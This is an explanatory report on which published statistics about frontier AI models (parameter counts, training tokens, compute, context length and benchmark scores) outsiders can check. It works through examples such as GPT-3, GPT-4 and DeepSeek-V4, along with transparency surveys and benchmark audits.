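# Which Headline Statistics About Frontier AI Models Outsiders Can Verify

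## The headline figures and what it means to check them

A large language model is a program, trained on an enormous amount of text, that writes by predicting one piece of text at a time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, build the most capable ones, known as frontier models. A company that releases such a model usually publishes some numbers about it: its size, the amount of text and computation used to train it, the amount of text it can take in at once, and its scores on standard tests. Newspapers, customers, investors and legislators then repeat these numbers, mostly without knowing which ones anyone outside the company has checked or could check.

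An outsider here is anyone without the developer's internal records, such as a member of the public, a paying customer or an academic researcher. Auditors and regulators with special access are a separate case. What an outsider can do depends heavily on whether the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it, or closed, meaning outsiders can only send it text through a paid interface (an API) and read its replies.

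### What each figure counts

A model's parameters, also called its weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and uses all of them to process every piece of text.

Many newer models have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the model's parameters to process any one piece of text. These models therefore have two parameter counts, the total and the number active at a time. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two open-weight models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active parameters for the larger model, V4-Pro, and 284 billion total and 13 billion active for the smaller, V4-Flash.

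*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the arrangement with an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, which has 47 billion parameters in total and 13 billion active. Each layer has eight parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router picks two of them for each token. If the shared parts hold *s* billion parameters and each expert holds *e* billion across all layers, then *s* + 8*e* = 47 and *s* + 2*e* = 13, so *e* is about 5.7 and *s* is about 1.7. (The guide's own breakdown, 5 billion shared and 5.25 billion per expert, matches the total but would make 15.5 billion active.) The computation per token depends on the 13 billion active parameters, but running the model requires enough memory for all 47 billion because every expert has to be loaded.

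Even a simple count depends on what is included. SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks AI hardware, lists the preview version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 1.6 trillion parameters and the August 2026 release, which has an extra module to speed up its output, at 1.7 trillion.

A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, often part of a word. The number of training tokens is the amount of text the model processed while learning. Estimates of computation count the same text again each time the model trains on it. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 33 trillion, 110 times as many.

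Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation on real numbers, such as an addition. The figure depends partly on what is counted as training. The research group Epoch AI counts the main training run and the training of any earlier model that the developer built on, and records later fine-tuning in a separate column, according to *Estimation*, the methods page for its database of models. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) puts the compute for a model's whole development, including experiments and failed attempts, at 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run.

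Context length is the maximum number of tokens a model accepts at once, including the user's documents and the conversation so far. GPT-3 accepted 2,048, and both DeepSeek-V4 models accept a million. The effective context length, the number of tokens a model can use before its accuracy falls badly, may be much smaller than the advertised one. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026), an engineering report on running the smaller model on AMD chips, lists memory set aside for 1,048,576 tokens but does not certify performance or quality with a million tokens filled.

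A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer matches exactly. The score also depends on the harness, meaning the software, prompts, tools and settings around the model, and on contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or answers in the training data. Contamination can let a model answer from memory instead of by reasoning.

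### The six in 6ND

Three of these figures hang together through a rule of thumb:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here *C* is training compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters used per token, and *D* is the number of training tokens. The factor of six comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). In the forward pass, which produces a prediction, the model multiplies nearly every parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. That is two operations per parameter, or 2*N* per token.

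Training then needs a backward pass to work out how to change the parameters so that the prediction improves. Brown and colleagues explain that this pass computes two sets of derivatives, one for the parameters and one for the intermediate values inside the model. Each set takes about as much computation as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes about twice as much and adds 4*N* operations per token. The total is then 6*N* per token, or 6*ND* for *D* tokens.

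For GPT-3:

$$6 \times (175 \times 10^{9}) \times (300 \times 10^{9}) = 3.15 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

The appendix by Brown and colleagues has 3.14 × 10²³, because it starts from the unrounded count of 174.6 billion.

The rule leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer. By Kaplan and colleagues' formulas, the omitted compute is *n*/(12*d*) times the 2*N* counted for the forward pass, where *n* is the context length in training and *d* is the model's internal width. GPT-3 had a width of 12,288 and a context of 2,048, so the rule omits about 1.4%. But if a model of the same width and ordinary design were trained on million-token texts, attention would take nearly seven times as much compute as everything the rule counts.

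Researchers also disagree somewhat about what *N* should include. Kaplan and colleagues excluded the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into numbers. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Chinchilla, an influential 2022 study of the same question, included them. The choice matters to researchers who fit curves to compute. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), the exponent that describes how fast a model improves with compute ranges from 0.065 to 0.074 depending on the formula. 6*ND* is best treated as a convention for stating compute, accurate enough for comparing models whose compute differs several-fold.

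The serious mistake in estimating a mixture-of-experts model's training compute is to use its total parameters instead of its active ones. With 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, the estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main training run is 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total of 1.6 trillion parameters gives 3.2 × 10²⁶, about 33 times too much. An error that large matters where a law attaches duties to a compute threshold.

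### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

In 2020 OpenAI published nearly all of these figures. For GPT-3 and seven smaller versions, Brown and colleagues listed the number of parameters, the number of layers, the width, the learning rate and the number of training tokens. They gave the compute in an appendix, along with the arithmetic behind it.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) leaves out the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the training compute, the construction of the dataset and the training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. One of its charts shows how well OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final performance from smaller models, but the training compute axis is rescaled so that GPT-4 sits at 1, so readers can't tell from it how much compute the training run used.

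The GPT-4 Technical Report has a long table of exam results, including a score around the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam. It also has a table of academic benchmarks, including 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was fairly frank about the reasons. He told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, according to Mollman (2023) in *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open*. Mollman suggested legal liability for copyrighted text in the training data as another possible motive, and noted that Sutskever had not replied when The Verge asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material.

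Since then, developers have differed in which figures they publish. Both of DeepSeek-V4's parameter counts are public, as are its token counts, context length, scores and weights. This is close to the 2020 style of disclosure and goes further in one respect, since OpenAI never released GPT-3's weights.

### Four grades of checking

A figure is *measured* when an outsider can obtain it directly. Anyone with enough disk space can download DeepSeek-V4-Pro and count its parameters.

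A figure is *bounded* when an outsider can show that it lies within some range. Epoch AI gives the figures in its database one of three 90% confidence intervals: a factor of 3 either way where the developer reports the details or the gaps are small, a factor of 10 where the estimate involves more guesswork, and a factor of 31 for speculative entries. GPT-4's training compute is in the last group because the estimate rests on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. With a factor of 31 either way, the top of the range is nearly a thousand times the bottom, so a bounded figure can still be very uncertain.

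A *cross-checked* figure is one that an outsider can show only to be consistent with other stated figures. For example, Kaplan and colleagues estimate the parameters of a standard model as 12 times the number of layers times the width squared. GPT-3's stated 96 layers and width of 12,288 give 173.9 billion, close to the stated 175 billion. A typing error or a carelessly invented figure is therefore unlikely, but all the stated figures came from the same company, and carefully invented ones would also agree. The agreement between GPT-3's stated compute and its other figures is even weaker evidence, because Brown and colleagues calculated the compute from those figures, as six times the parameters times the training tokens.

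The last group is figures *taken on trust*, where an outsider can do none of these things. DeepSeek's figure of 33 trillion training tokens is close to this, since the downloaded files don't record how much text the model was trained on. The 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP worked out above has the same weakness, because an outsider can measure one of its factors but has to trust DeepSeek for the other.

Each grade applies to a figure for a particular model at a particular time. A closed model's parameter count moves from trusted to measured when its developer releases the weights. Outsiders can no longer rerun the tests behind a closed model's scores once its developer removes it from the API.

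### True, reproducible, meaningful

Verifying a headline figure can mean checking at least three things: whether it is true, whether someone else can reproduce it, and whether it means what readers think it means.

Outsiders may be unable to reproduce a figure even if it is true. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* says OpenAI's human raters preferred GPT-4's answers to those of its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on 70.2% of 5,214 prompts. There is no particular reason to doubt this, but the prompts came from users of ChatGPT and OpenAI's API, so an outsider repeating the comparison would have to use different ones.

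Benchmark scores tend to be easier to reproduce than to interpret. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that most benchmarks are public, so others can reproduce the results, but that researchers mostly report a score as if it were the ability itself. Whether a score is good evidence of the ability is a question of construct validity, a term from psychological testing. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence on construct validity. One of their examples is AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its question writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score would not predict how well a model handles large numbers, and rerunning the test would not reveal this limitation.

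Readers can also draw a wrong conclusion from a correct figure that looks like a plain physical fact. One model's count of 1.6 trillion parameters is correct and easy to check, but a reader may assume that the model uses all of them for each word. It uses 49 billion, so that reader would overestimate the work per word by a factor of 33.

### Why a company publishes, withholds or exaggerates

Economists have a standard argument that developers' silence about quality should not last, which *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) traces to work by Viscusi, Grossman and Milgrom around 1980. Suppose a model's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, each developer knows its own model's quality, and buyers can verify whatever a developer publishes. If no one publishes, buyers assume the average, 50, so every developer above 50 gains by publishing. Buyers then assume that the developers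 still silent average 25, so those above 25 publish too. This process, called unraveling, continues until only the worst developer has nothing to gain by publishing.

This process stops early if publishing puts the developer at a disadvantage. If publishing gives rivals an advantage worth 15 points, a developer of quality *t* is indifferent between publishing and staying silent when *t* − 15 equals the quality buyers assume silent developers have, which is *t*/2. That gives *t* = 30, so every developer below 30 stays silent. If the advantage is worth 30 points, the cut-off rises to 60. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) gives the example of a drink maker whose list of ingredients would reveal a secret recipe.

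*Random Disclosure Costs* adds that a company usually knows this cost better than outsiders do, since it depends partly on how easily others could copy the technology. So when a developer withholds a figure, buyers cannot tell whether the figure is poor or the secret is valuable. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, but the model's scores were excellent, and it would have been foolish to infer from the missing figure that it was small.

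A company may also stay silent because it does not know the answer. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) found that firms selling AI systems to American government agencies often had no access to information about the training data of the models in their products. In *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), a survey of what developers disclose, a few developers likewise explained a gap by saying that another party held the information.

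A published figure reaches every audience at once, and those audiences want different things from it. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, vendors worried that public-records laws would expose what they told an agency, and that competitors could use the information to reverse-engineer their systems. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that a developer loses little or nothing by publishing what its competitors already know. Some figures, such as context length, are hard to withhold because customers need them to use the product.

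Developers may have reasons to overstate or understate training compute. A large figure may impress investors as a sign of resources, but it may also bring duties from a regulator. A company that sells efficiency would rather have a small one. *DeepSeek-V4*, for example, advertises that V4-Pro needs only 27% of its predecessor's computation per token at a context of a million tokens. An outsider who suspects a compute figure is wrong therefore cannot assume whether it is too high or too low. Benchmark scores are more likely to be overstated, because nearly every audience prefers higher ones. A developer can also make a score look better without saying anything false, through selective disclosure, which means publishing the best of several results without reporting the others.

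### When lying is costly

The unraveling argument assumes that buyers can verify what a company publishes. If they can't, and there is no penalty for lying, buyers learn nothing from a figure, because a developer with a bad result will publish the same claim as a developer with a good one. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) studies the case between these two, in which a sender wants to look better than it is but is penalized for misrepresentation.

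In Kartik's model, the sender almost always exaggerates, but its claims are still informative. Suppose a strong developer overstates its figure by 5 points. A weak one might have to overstate by 20 to look the same, and a developer loses more by telling a bigger lie, so over much of the range the better developer still makes the higher claim. A reader who knows the usual amount of exaggeration can subtract it. This fails at the top of the scale, where senders have no room left to exaggerate and those of differing quality cluster at the highest claims. How much senders exaggerate and how much a reader can learn both depend on how much senders lose by lying.

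Publishing a false figure can do an AI developer serious harm, even when no outsider can check the figure today. Employees know the real number. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* lists auditors, whistleblowers and accidents as ways in which concealed information comes out, leading to punishment or a damaged reputation, and a false figure can come out in the same ways. A company can also deliberately increase the harm it would suffer if its claim proved false. A 2023 brief from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes costly signals, which are statements or actions that harm the sender if it doesn't follow through on them. A developer sends such a signal when it announces a parameter count and promises to release the weights next month, since anyone who downloads the weights could discover a false count.

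The protection is weakest where definitions are loose. If a company claims 300 billion training tokens but used 30 billion, it is lying, and many of its staff could expose it. A company risks little by picking the harness in which its model does best, or by quoting the context length its servers accept, because neither is a lie. So a token count that outsiders can't check may well be closer to the truth than a reproducible benchmark score.

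## What developers publish and what they withhold

The best-known survey of what AI companies disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a group led from Stanford University has run since 2023. The third and latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), came out in December 2025 and scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators.

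The indicators cover what went into a model, such as data and compute (34 indicators), the model itself (30), and how people use it after release (36). The team judged each company on one flagship model, such as OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5. Two members scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies then saw their scores and could correct or add to their disclosures, which raised the average score by about 10 points.

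The final average was 40.7 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history. xAI, which makes Grok, and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, each scored 14.

A company earns a point for publishing a figure, whether or not the figure is true. The scorers are outsiders too, so a developer would get the point even for a false token count. Since 2025, a company can also earn some points by explaining that it lacks the information and naming the company that has it.

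A developer can score high even when outsiders can check little of what it publishes. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, came second with 72. It gives the size, training data size and training compute of its flagship model, Palmyra X5, but the model is closed, so outsiders mostly have to take these figures on trust. Alibaba scored only 26, yet anyone can download its Qwen 3 and count the parameters.

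### Training data and compute

The 13 companies were especially secretive about training data and compute. They averaged 15% on the five indicators about the data's properties, such as its size and mix of languages, and eight scored zero. The other five, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer, disclosed the size of their data.

The average score on the nine compute indicators was 26%, or 12% without IBM and Writer, which both got full marks. Only those two companies stated how much compute the final training run took. Nine companies named their compute provider, which is easy to reveal, but an outsider can infer very little from it about the size of the run. OpenAI and Anthropic scored zero on compute.

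IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million. Only $2 million of that went on the final pre-training run, so a cost figure depends heavily on what it covers. IBM's openness is mildly encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how open frontier developers are. Wan and colleagues observe that the developers of the models that Epoch AI estimates used the most compute disclose the least about it.

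Google gave the Index team an unusually specific reason for withholding its compute. It argued that compute and parameter counts, combined with a description of the architecture and data, could help competitors and attackers reconstruct its methods. There is something to this. Under the rule *C* ≈ 6*ND*, anyone who has two of the three figures can work out the third. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP and 1.2 trillion training tokens. If both figures describe the same complete run, then

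$$N \approx \frac{6.00 \times 10^{23}}{6 \times (1.2 \times 10^{12})} \approx 8.3 \times 10^{10}$$

and the model used about 83 billion parameters per token. In 2025 AI21 disclosed neither figure.

Open-weight developers tend to give more of these figures, but rarely all. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, randomly sampled 40 of the 64 eligible technical reports on open-weight models linked in the documentation of transformers, a widely used code library from the company Hugging Face. Of the 40, 29 give the number of training tokens, 12 give the compute, and two describe the mixture of training data well enough to rebuild it. Only one, the report on OLMoE, gives all three.

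Two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read and coded every report for this study. A third, Grok 4.7, settled their disagreements, and a script confirmed that the passages they quoted exist. No human has checked the results. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was high for token counts (0.81) and compute (0.88) but only 0.30 for the data mixture. The result of one report in 40 depends on the data mixture, so it is the least certain, though the true number could not exceed 12 if the compute count is right.

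The reports also date from 2020 to 2026, and only two are from 2026, so the sample is a poor guide to current practice. It leaves out the 80 model designs in the library whose documentation links to no paper. These are the least documented, so disclosure for open-weight models is probably somewhat worse than in the sample.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) similarly finds that none of 16 notable open releases includes the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. Full release is possible, though, and the report's introduction mentions a Swiss public consortium that published its model's weights, data and training code.

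A developer can also become less open from one model to the next. Türkoğlu's coders found a compute figure in the 2024 report on DeepSeek-V3 but none in the report on DeepSeek-V4.

### Has disclosure got worse?

The figure fell from 58 to 41 in a year, but the two results are not directly comparable because both the criteria and the list of companies changed. Stanford University (2025) noted the change in criteria when it announced the results. The change in companies matters more than one might expect.

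Nine companies appear in both editions, and their average fell from about 55 to 49. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, while the five companies that dropped out had averaged more than 60 in 2024. So only about 6 points of the 17-point drop come from companies scored both times.

Even those 6 points are hard to interpret, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Another 55 were new, and the team made the remaining 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging old ones. Many became stricter. For example, in 2024 a company could get a point for any clear description of what its model can do, even an incomplete one, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for.

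The way the team collected information also changed. In 2024 every company wrote its own report for the Index, and many disclosed information for the first time. In 2025 only 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to write one, down from 74%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The team compiled the other six reports from public documents, and those six companies scored an average of 25, against 54 for the seven that wrote their own. Part of the gap is presumably because secretive companies are more likely to decline, but companies that write their own reports can also reveal facts that aren't in public documents.

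Comparing one company's answers to the same question from year to year gives better evidence of a decline in disclosure. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. AI21 stopped disclosing its compute and token count.

Meta's case is more debatable. In 2024 it disclosed that it had used 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. In 2025 it reported 7.38 million GPU-hours on H100 chips (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), but not the number of chips. Wan and colleagues count this as a partial regression. However, the newer figure is more useful for estimating training compute, because a chip count helps little without the length of the run.

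Meta reported its GPU-hours, but the Index did not give Meta the point for training compute. Türkoğlu counted a similar statement about OLMoE, that training took about 10 days on 256 H100 chips, as disclosure of compute. The two surveys' counts of developers that disclose compute are therefore not comparable.

Some companies' scores changed a lot. Mistral, a French developer, fell from 55 to 18, Meta from 60 to 31 and OpenAI from 49 to 35, while IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72. Several large developers probably disclosed less in 2025, but the fall in the average greatly exaggerates the change.

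Surveys with different questions also rank companies differently. *Silent Updates* (2026) scored nine developers on what they disclose about changes to their models after release. The average was 44.4% of the maximum, and OpenAI came first with 62.2%. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for models used in the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 questions about the documentation that the EU's AI Act calls for, with an average of 64.1%. OpenAI's two open-weight GPT-OSS models got 31 points out of 42, or 74%, compared with 35% for its closed o3 in the Index. Because a transparency score depends on the model and the questions, it isn't a general grade for the company.

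### Benchmark scores without their settings

Developers are much more willing to publish benchmark scores. Of the 13 companies in the Index, only Midjourney did not publish any. Wan and colleagues point out that scores help sell a model. But only AI21 and IBM released the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat the tests, and no company adequately reported contamination, the overlap between its training data and the test questions.

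A score in a launch report usually appears beside the scores of rival models, which may not be comparable. Türkoğlu found that in eight of the 40 reports, the developer reran all the rival models under one setup. In 22, the developer copied at least some of the rival scores from other reports, which may have used a different harness. Eight of the 40 reports included a third-party evaluation.

A report can document a model's scores well but not its training, or the reverse. The Mistral 7B report reran every comparison model and mentioned an independent human evaluation, but it did not disclose the training data, token count or compute. The OLMoE report disclosed all three but had no third-party evaluation.

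The largest audit of published scores, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), covers far more than launch reports. It combined 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, drawn from leaderboards, evaluation software and volunteers' contributions, and checked whether each result came with the minimum information needed to rerun the test. For an ordinary benchmark, this was only two settings, temperature (which controls how randomly the model chooses words) and maximum output length. Benchmarks in which a model acts over many steps required a few more details, such as the harness.

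Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of these settings. In the 180 cases in the audit where both the developer and an outsider had tested the same model on the same benchmark, the outsiders' records contained an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' records contained none.

That zero probably overstates the problem, because the database treats a setting as missing if it isn't in the record, even if the developer published it in a document that nobody transcribed. Such gaps seem to affect another result of the audit too. Reuel and colleagues report that the median benchmark has only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for, but much of this documentation comes from automatically generated cards, which exist for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks with scores for OpenAI's GPT-5, documentation was 93% complete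 for those with a card and 11% complete for those without. The median benchmark has no card, so the 10.7% mostly reflects how many cards the software has generated.

The audit found that 98.2% of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs have a score from only one party, so readers have no second score to compare it with. That party is often an independent tester. For example, 87% of the results for GPT-5 come from outsiders. Developers are more often the only source on benchmarks that test models as agents (15.1%) than on safety benchmarks (0.8%).

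When several organizations scored the same model on the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% of the scale in 94 of 181 cases (51.9%). These cases are a tiny part of the collection and exist only because several organizations happened to test the same thing, so they don't show how often published scores in general are off by this much.

Reuel and colleagues also give a much lower divergence rate, 7.2%, calculated over all of the roughly 900 model-benchmark pairs with more than one reporter. This rate underestimates how often testers disagree, because most of those pairs have no scores that can be compared. They yield only 181 groups with comparable scores. For cases that can be compared, 51.9% is the better estimate.

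Some of the disagreement may come from comparing different models under one name. In one of the audit's examples, Llama 3.2 scored 20.9% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, according to Hugging Face and 61.8% according to Arcadia Impact, another tester. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, and this gap could easily arise if one organization tested a small version and the other a large one. One model can also have two names. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model, with different safeguards. Differences in harness and settings can also produce gaps, which may be why three organizations' scores for GPT-5 on a mathematics test range from 84.7% to 98.9%.

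### Which figures four developers give

Developers often release a frontier model with a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities and safety testing. The card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, is 319 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card*, a review on the forum LessWrong. But *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the model's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

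System cards can also change after release. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and revised it six days later to clarify, among other things, which alignment tests the company had built after training. Anyone who cites a figure from a system card should therefore record the date of the version they used.

The table below shows which of the five headline figures four developers publish, with the model each answer refers to in brackets.

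| Figure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | No (Fable 5) | No (o3) | No (Gemini 2.5) | Yes (V4) |
| Training tokens | No (Claude 4) | No (o3) | No (Gemini 2.5) | Yes (V4) |
| Training compute | No (Claude 4) | No (o3) | No (Gemini 2.5) | No (V4) |
| Context length | Yes (Fable 5) | – | – | Yes (V4) |
| Benchmark scores | Yes (Claude 4) | Yes (GPT-6 Astra) | Yes (Gemini 2.5) | Yes (V4) |

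The answers for Claude 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 come from the Index and describe practice in 2025. Context length is marked with dashes because the Index has no indicator for it. Developers tend to give that figure in their product documentation. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page, for example, lists a context window of a million tokens next to the prices. Developers also use benchmark scores in their advertising. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page opens with results such as 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark.

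None of the four gives training compute, though outsiders can estimate DeepSeek's from its active parameters and training tokens. Both figures are missing for the three closed models in that row, so estimates of their compute have to start from other evidence.

Even a figure that was accurate at launch may not describe the model a customer is using. Many customers reach open-weight models through hosting companies, which may compress the models by storing their parameters at lower precision. *Silent Updates* scored seven such hosts and found that six met three of its four criteria for transparency. The main gap was incomplete disclosure of compression and of the original developer's changes to the model. A customer who gets worse results than the published score may therefore be unable to tell whether the score was wrong or the host is running a different version.

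## What can be read from released weights

An open-weight model consists of large files that hold its parameters and a small text file, called the configuration, that describes how the parameters fit together. With these files, anyone can count the total parameters, work out how many are active for each token, and look up the configured context length.

Anyone who has the files for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, can still check the model's size, even though customers can no longer rely on getting it from DeepSeek's own API. From 14 September 2026, the company redirected requests for V4-Pro to a newer model, V4.1-Flash (DeepSeek, 2026).

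### Counting the parameters

Each weight file contains tables of numbers, called tensors, and begins with a header that gives every tensor's name, dimensions and number format. A short script can count these numbers by multiplying the dimensions of each tensor and adding up the results. The script needs only the headers, so an outsider doesn't have to run the model or even download all of it.

The number format can cause mistakes in counting parameters. V4-Pro's routed experts, which hold most of its parameters, use four bits per parameter. If a file packs two parameters into one byte, a script that counts each byte as one parameter will find about half the true number.

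Calculating the count separately from the configuration catches this kind of error. Epoch AI uses the same method when a developer describes a model's design but not its size: work out the parameters in each layer, then add up the layers. A copy of V4-Pro's configuration on Hugging Face gives 61 layers and a width of 7,168. Each layer has 384 routed experts, of which a token uses six, and one shared expert that every token uses. An expert has three tables of 7,168 by 3,072 numbers, so it holds

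$$3 \times 7{,}168 \times 3{,}072 \approx 66.1 \text{ million parameters.}$$

Multiplying the number of parameters in one expert by 385 experts and 61 layers gives 1.55 trillion. Each token uses only seven experts per layer, so the same calculation for active parameters gives 28.2 billion. The active count also includes the attention parameters, which every token uses, and usually the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back.

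| Part of the model | Total (billions) | Active per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1,551.4 | 28.2 |
| Attention (main tables) | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| Input and output tables | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Sum | 1,571.6 | 48.4 |

These sums leave out some small components, and both are within 2% of DeepSeek's figures of 1.6 trillion and 49 billion.

The file sizes are also consistent with the model's dimensions. The input table has 129,280 rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and 7,168 columns. At two bytes per number, it takes up 1.85 GB, the size of the first weight file in DeepSeek's listing. Most of the other files are 13.9 GB. The routed experts in one layer take up 12.7 GB at four bits each, so DeepSeek seems to have put one layer in each file, with attention, the shared expert and scaling factors filling the rest.

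The active parameter count is slightly less certain than the total. Outsiders can count the total from the tensors in the files, but the active count also depends on the number of experts used per token, which is a setting. The model would still load if someone changed that setting from six to eight, so a developer could misstate it. However, the model would probably write worse text at a setting it wasn't trained with, and users would have a good chance of noticing.

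The calculation also requires some understanding of the design. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* has a stated 2.8 trillion parameters. Its main width is 7,168, but its experts work at a compressed width of 3,584. With the compressed width, the experts, 896 in each of 92 layers, have 2.7 trillion parameters in total. An outsider who used the main width would get 5.4 trillion and might wrongly accuse Moonshot of understating the size.

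Some models have no single active parameter count. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters and uses 8 billion per token when reading input but 16 billion when writing output. Rounded totals can also be slightly misleading. NVIDIA (2026) lists the August release of V4-Pro at 1.65 trillion parameters, so part of the apparent increase from 1.6 to 1.7 trillion between the two releases comes from rounding.

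The same configuration file gives the configured context length, a maximum of 1,048,576 positions. It also shows that this limit was extended from an original 65,536, a factor of 16, with a method called YaRN. An outsider can read the configured limit from the file, but not the effective context length.

### What the files leave out

The size of a model's published files doesn't show how much text it was trained on. Training repeatedly overwrites the same parameters, and the files contain only the final values. *DeepSeek-V4* gives a maximum batch size of 94.4 million tokens for V4-Pro, so training on 33 trillion tokens took at least about 350,000 updates. Training the same model on a tenth of the text would have produced files of the same size.

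The files therefore record neither the training tokens nor the compute, and some of the compute doesn't affect the final values. When training became unstable, DeepSeek's engineers sometimes rolled the model back to an earlier state, which discarded the work done since then. After the main run, they trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them. Someone who downloads V4-Pro gets neither the specialists nor any record of the compute used to train them. The files also don't show failed runs or small-scale experiments.

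Outsiders also can't identify most of the training data's sources from the weights. If a model can recite a long passage word for word, it was presumably trained on that passage, but this is little evidence about the rest of the data. The official model card for *DeepSeek-V4* divides the pre-training data into public material from the internet and material licensed from other companies, without naming any source or giving a token count.

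### Checking DeepSeek-V3's tokens against its chip-hours

A developer that publishes its token count and its chip time gives outsiders something to compare. DeepSeek did this in December 2024 in its technical report on an older model, DeepSeek-V3. It stated 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion training tokens and 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. By the 6*ND* rule, the main training run took

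$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP.}$$

Dividing by the stated chip time, in seconds, gives the average speed of each chip:

$$\frac{3.3 \times 10^{24}}{2.788 \times 10^{6} \times 3{,}600} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{14} \text{ FLOP per second,}$$

or about 330 trillion operations per second. The chip-hours include 124,000 for extending the context and for post-training, which the 14.8 trillion tokens don't cover. Without those hours the speed is about 340 trillion.

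DeepSeek did most of V3's large multiplications in 8 bits and the more sensitive steps at higher precision. An H800 is rated at about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers. The chips therefore averaged 33% of the 16-bit rating, or 17% of the 8-bit rating. Epoch AI puts typical utilization in large training runs at 30% to 50%, so DeepSeek's figure is ordinary by the 16-bit rating but low by the 8-bit one. However, the higher-precision steps would have slowed the run, and the H800 has slower links between chips than the H100 because it was made to comply with American export rules.

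So the figures are plausible together. If DeepSeek had stated 300,000 chip-hours, the implied speed would have exceeded the chip's maximum, and readers could have shown that at least one figure was wrong. But the check only catches large errors. At the full 8-bit rating, the run would have taken about 460,000 hours, so DeepSeek could have understated its chip time sixfold before the claim became physically impossible. Assuming the chips ran at 30% to 50% of their 16-bit rating gives a more realistic range of 1.8 to 3.1 million hours.

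The check also can't detect errors that change both figures by the same factor. If DeepSeek had used 7.4 trillion tokens and 1.394 million chip-hours but reported twice as much of each, the calculated speed per chip would be the same. An outsider can measure the number of parameters, but can only check the tokens and chip-hours against each other.

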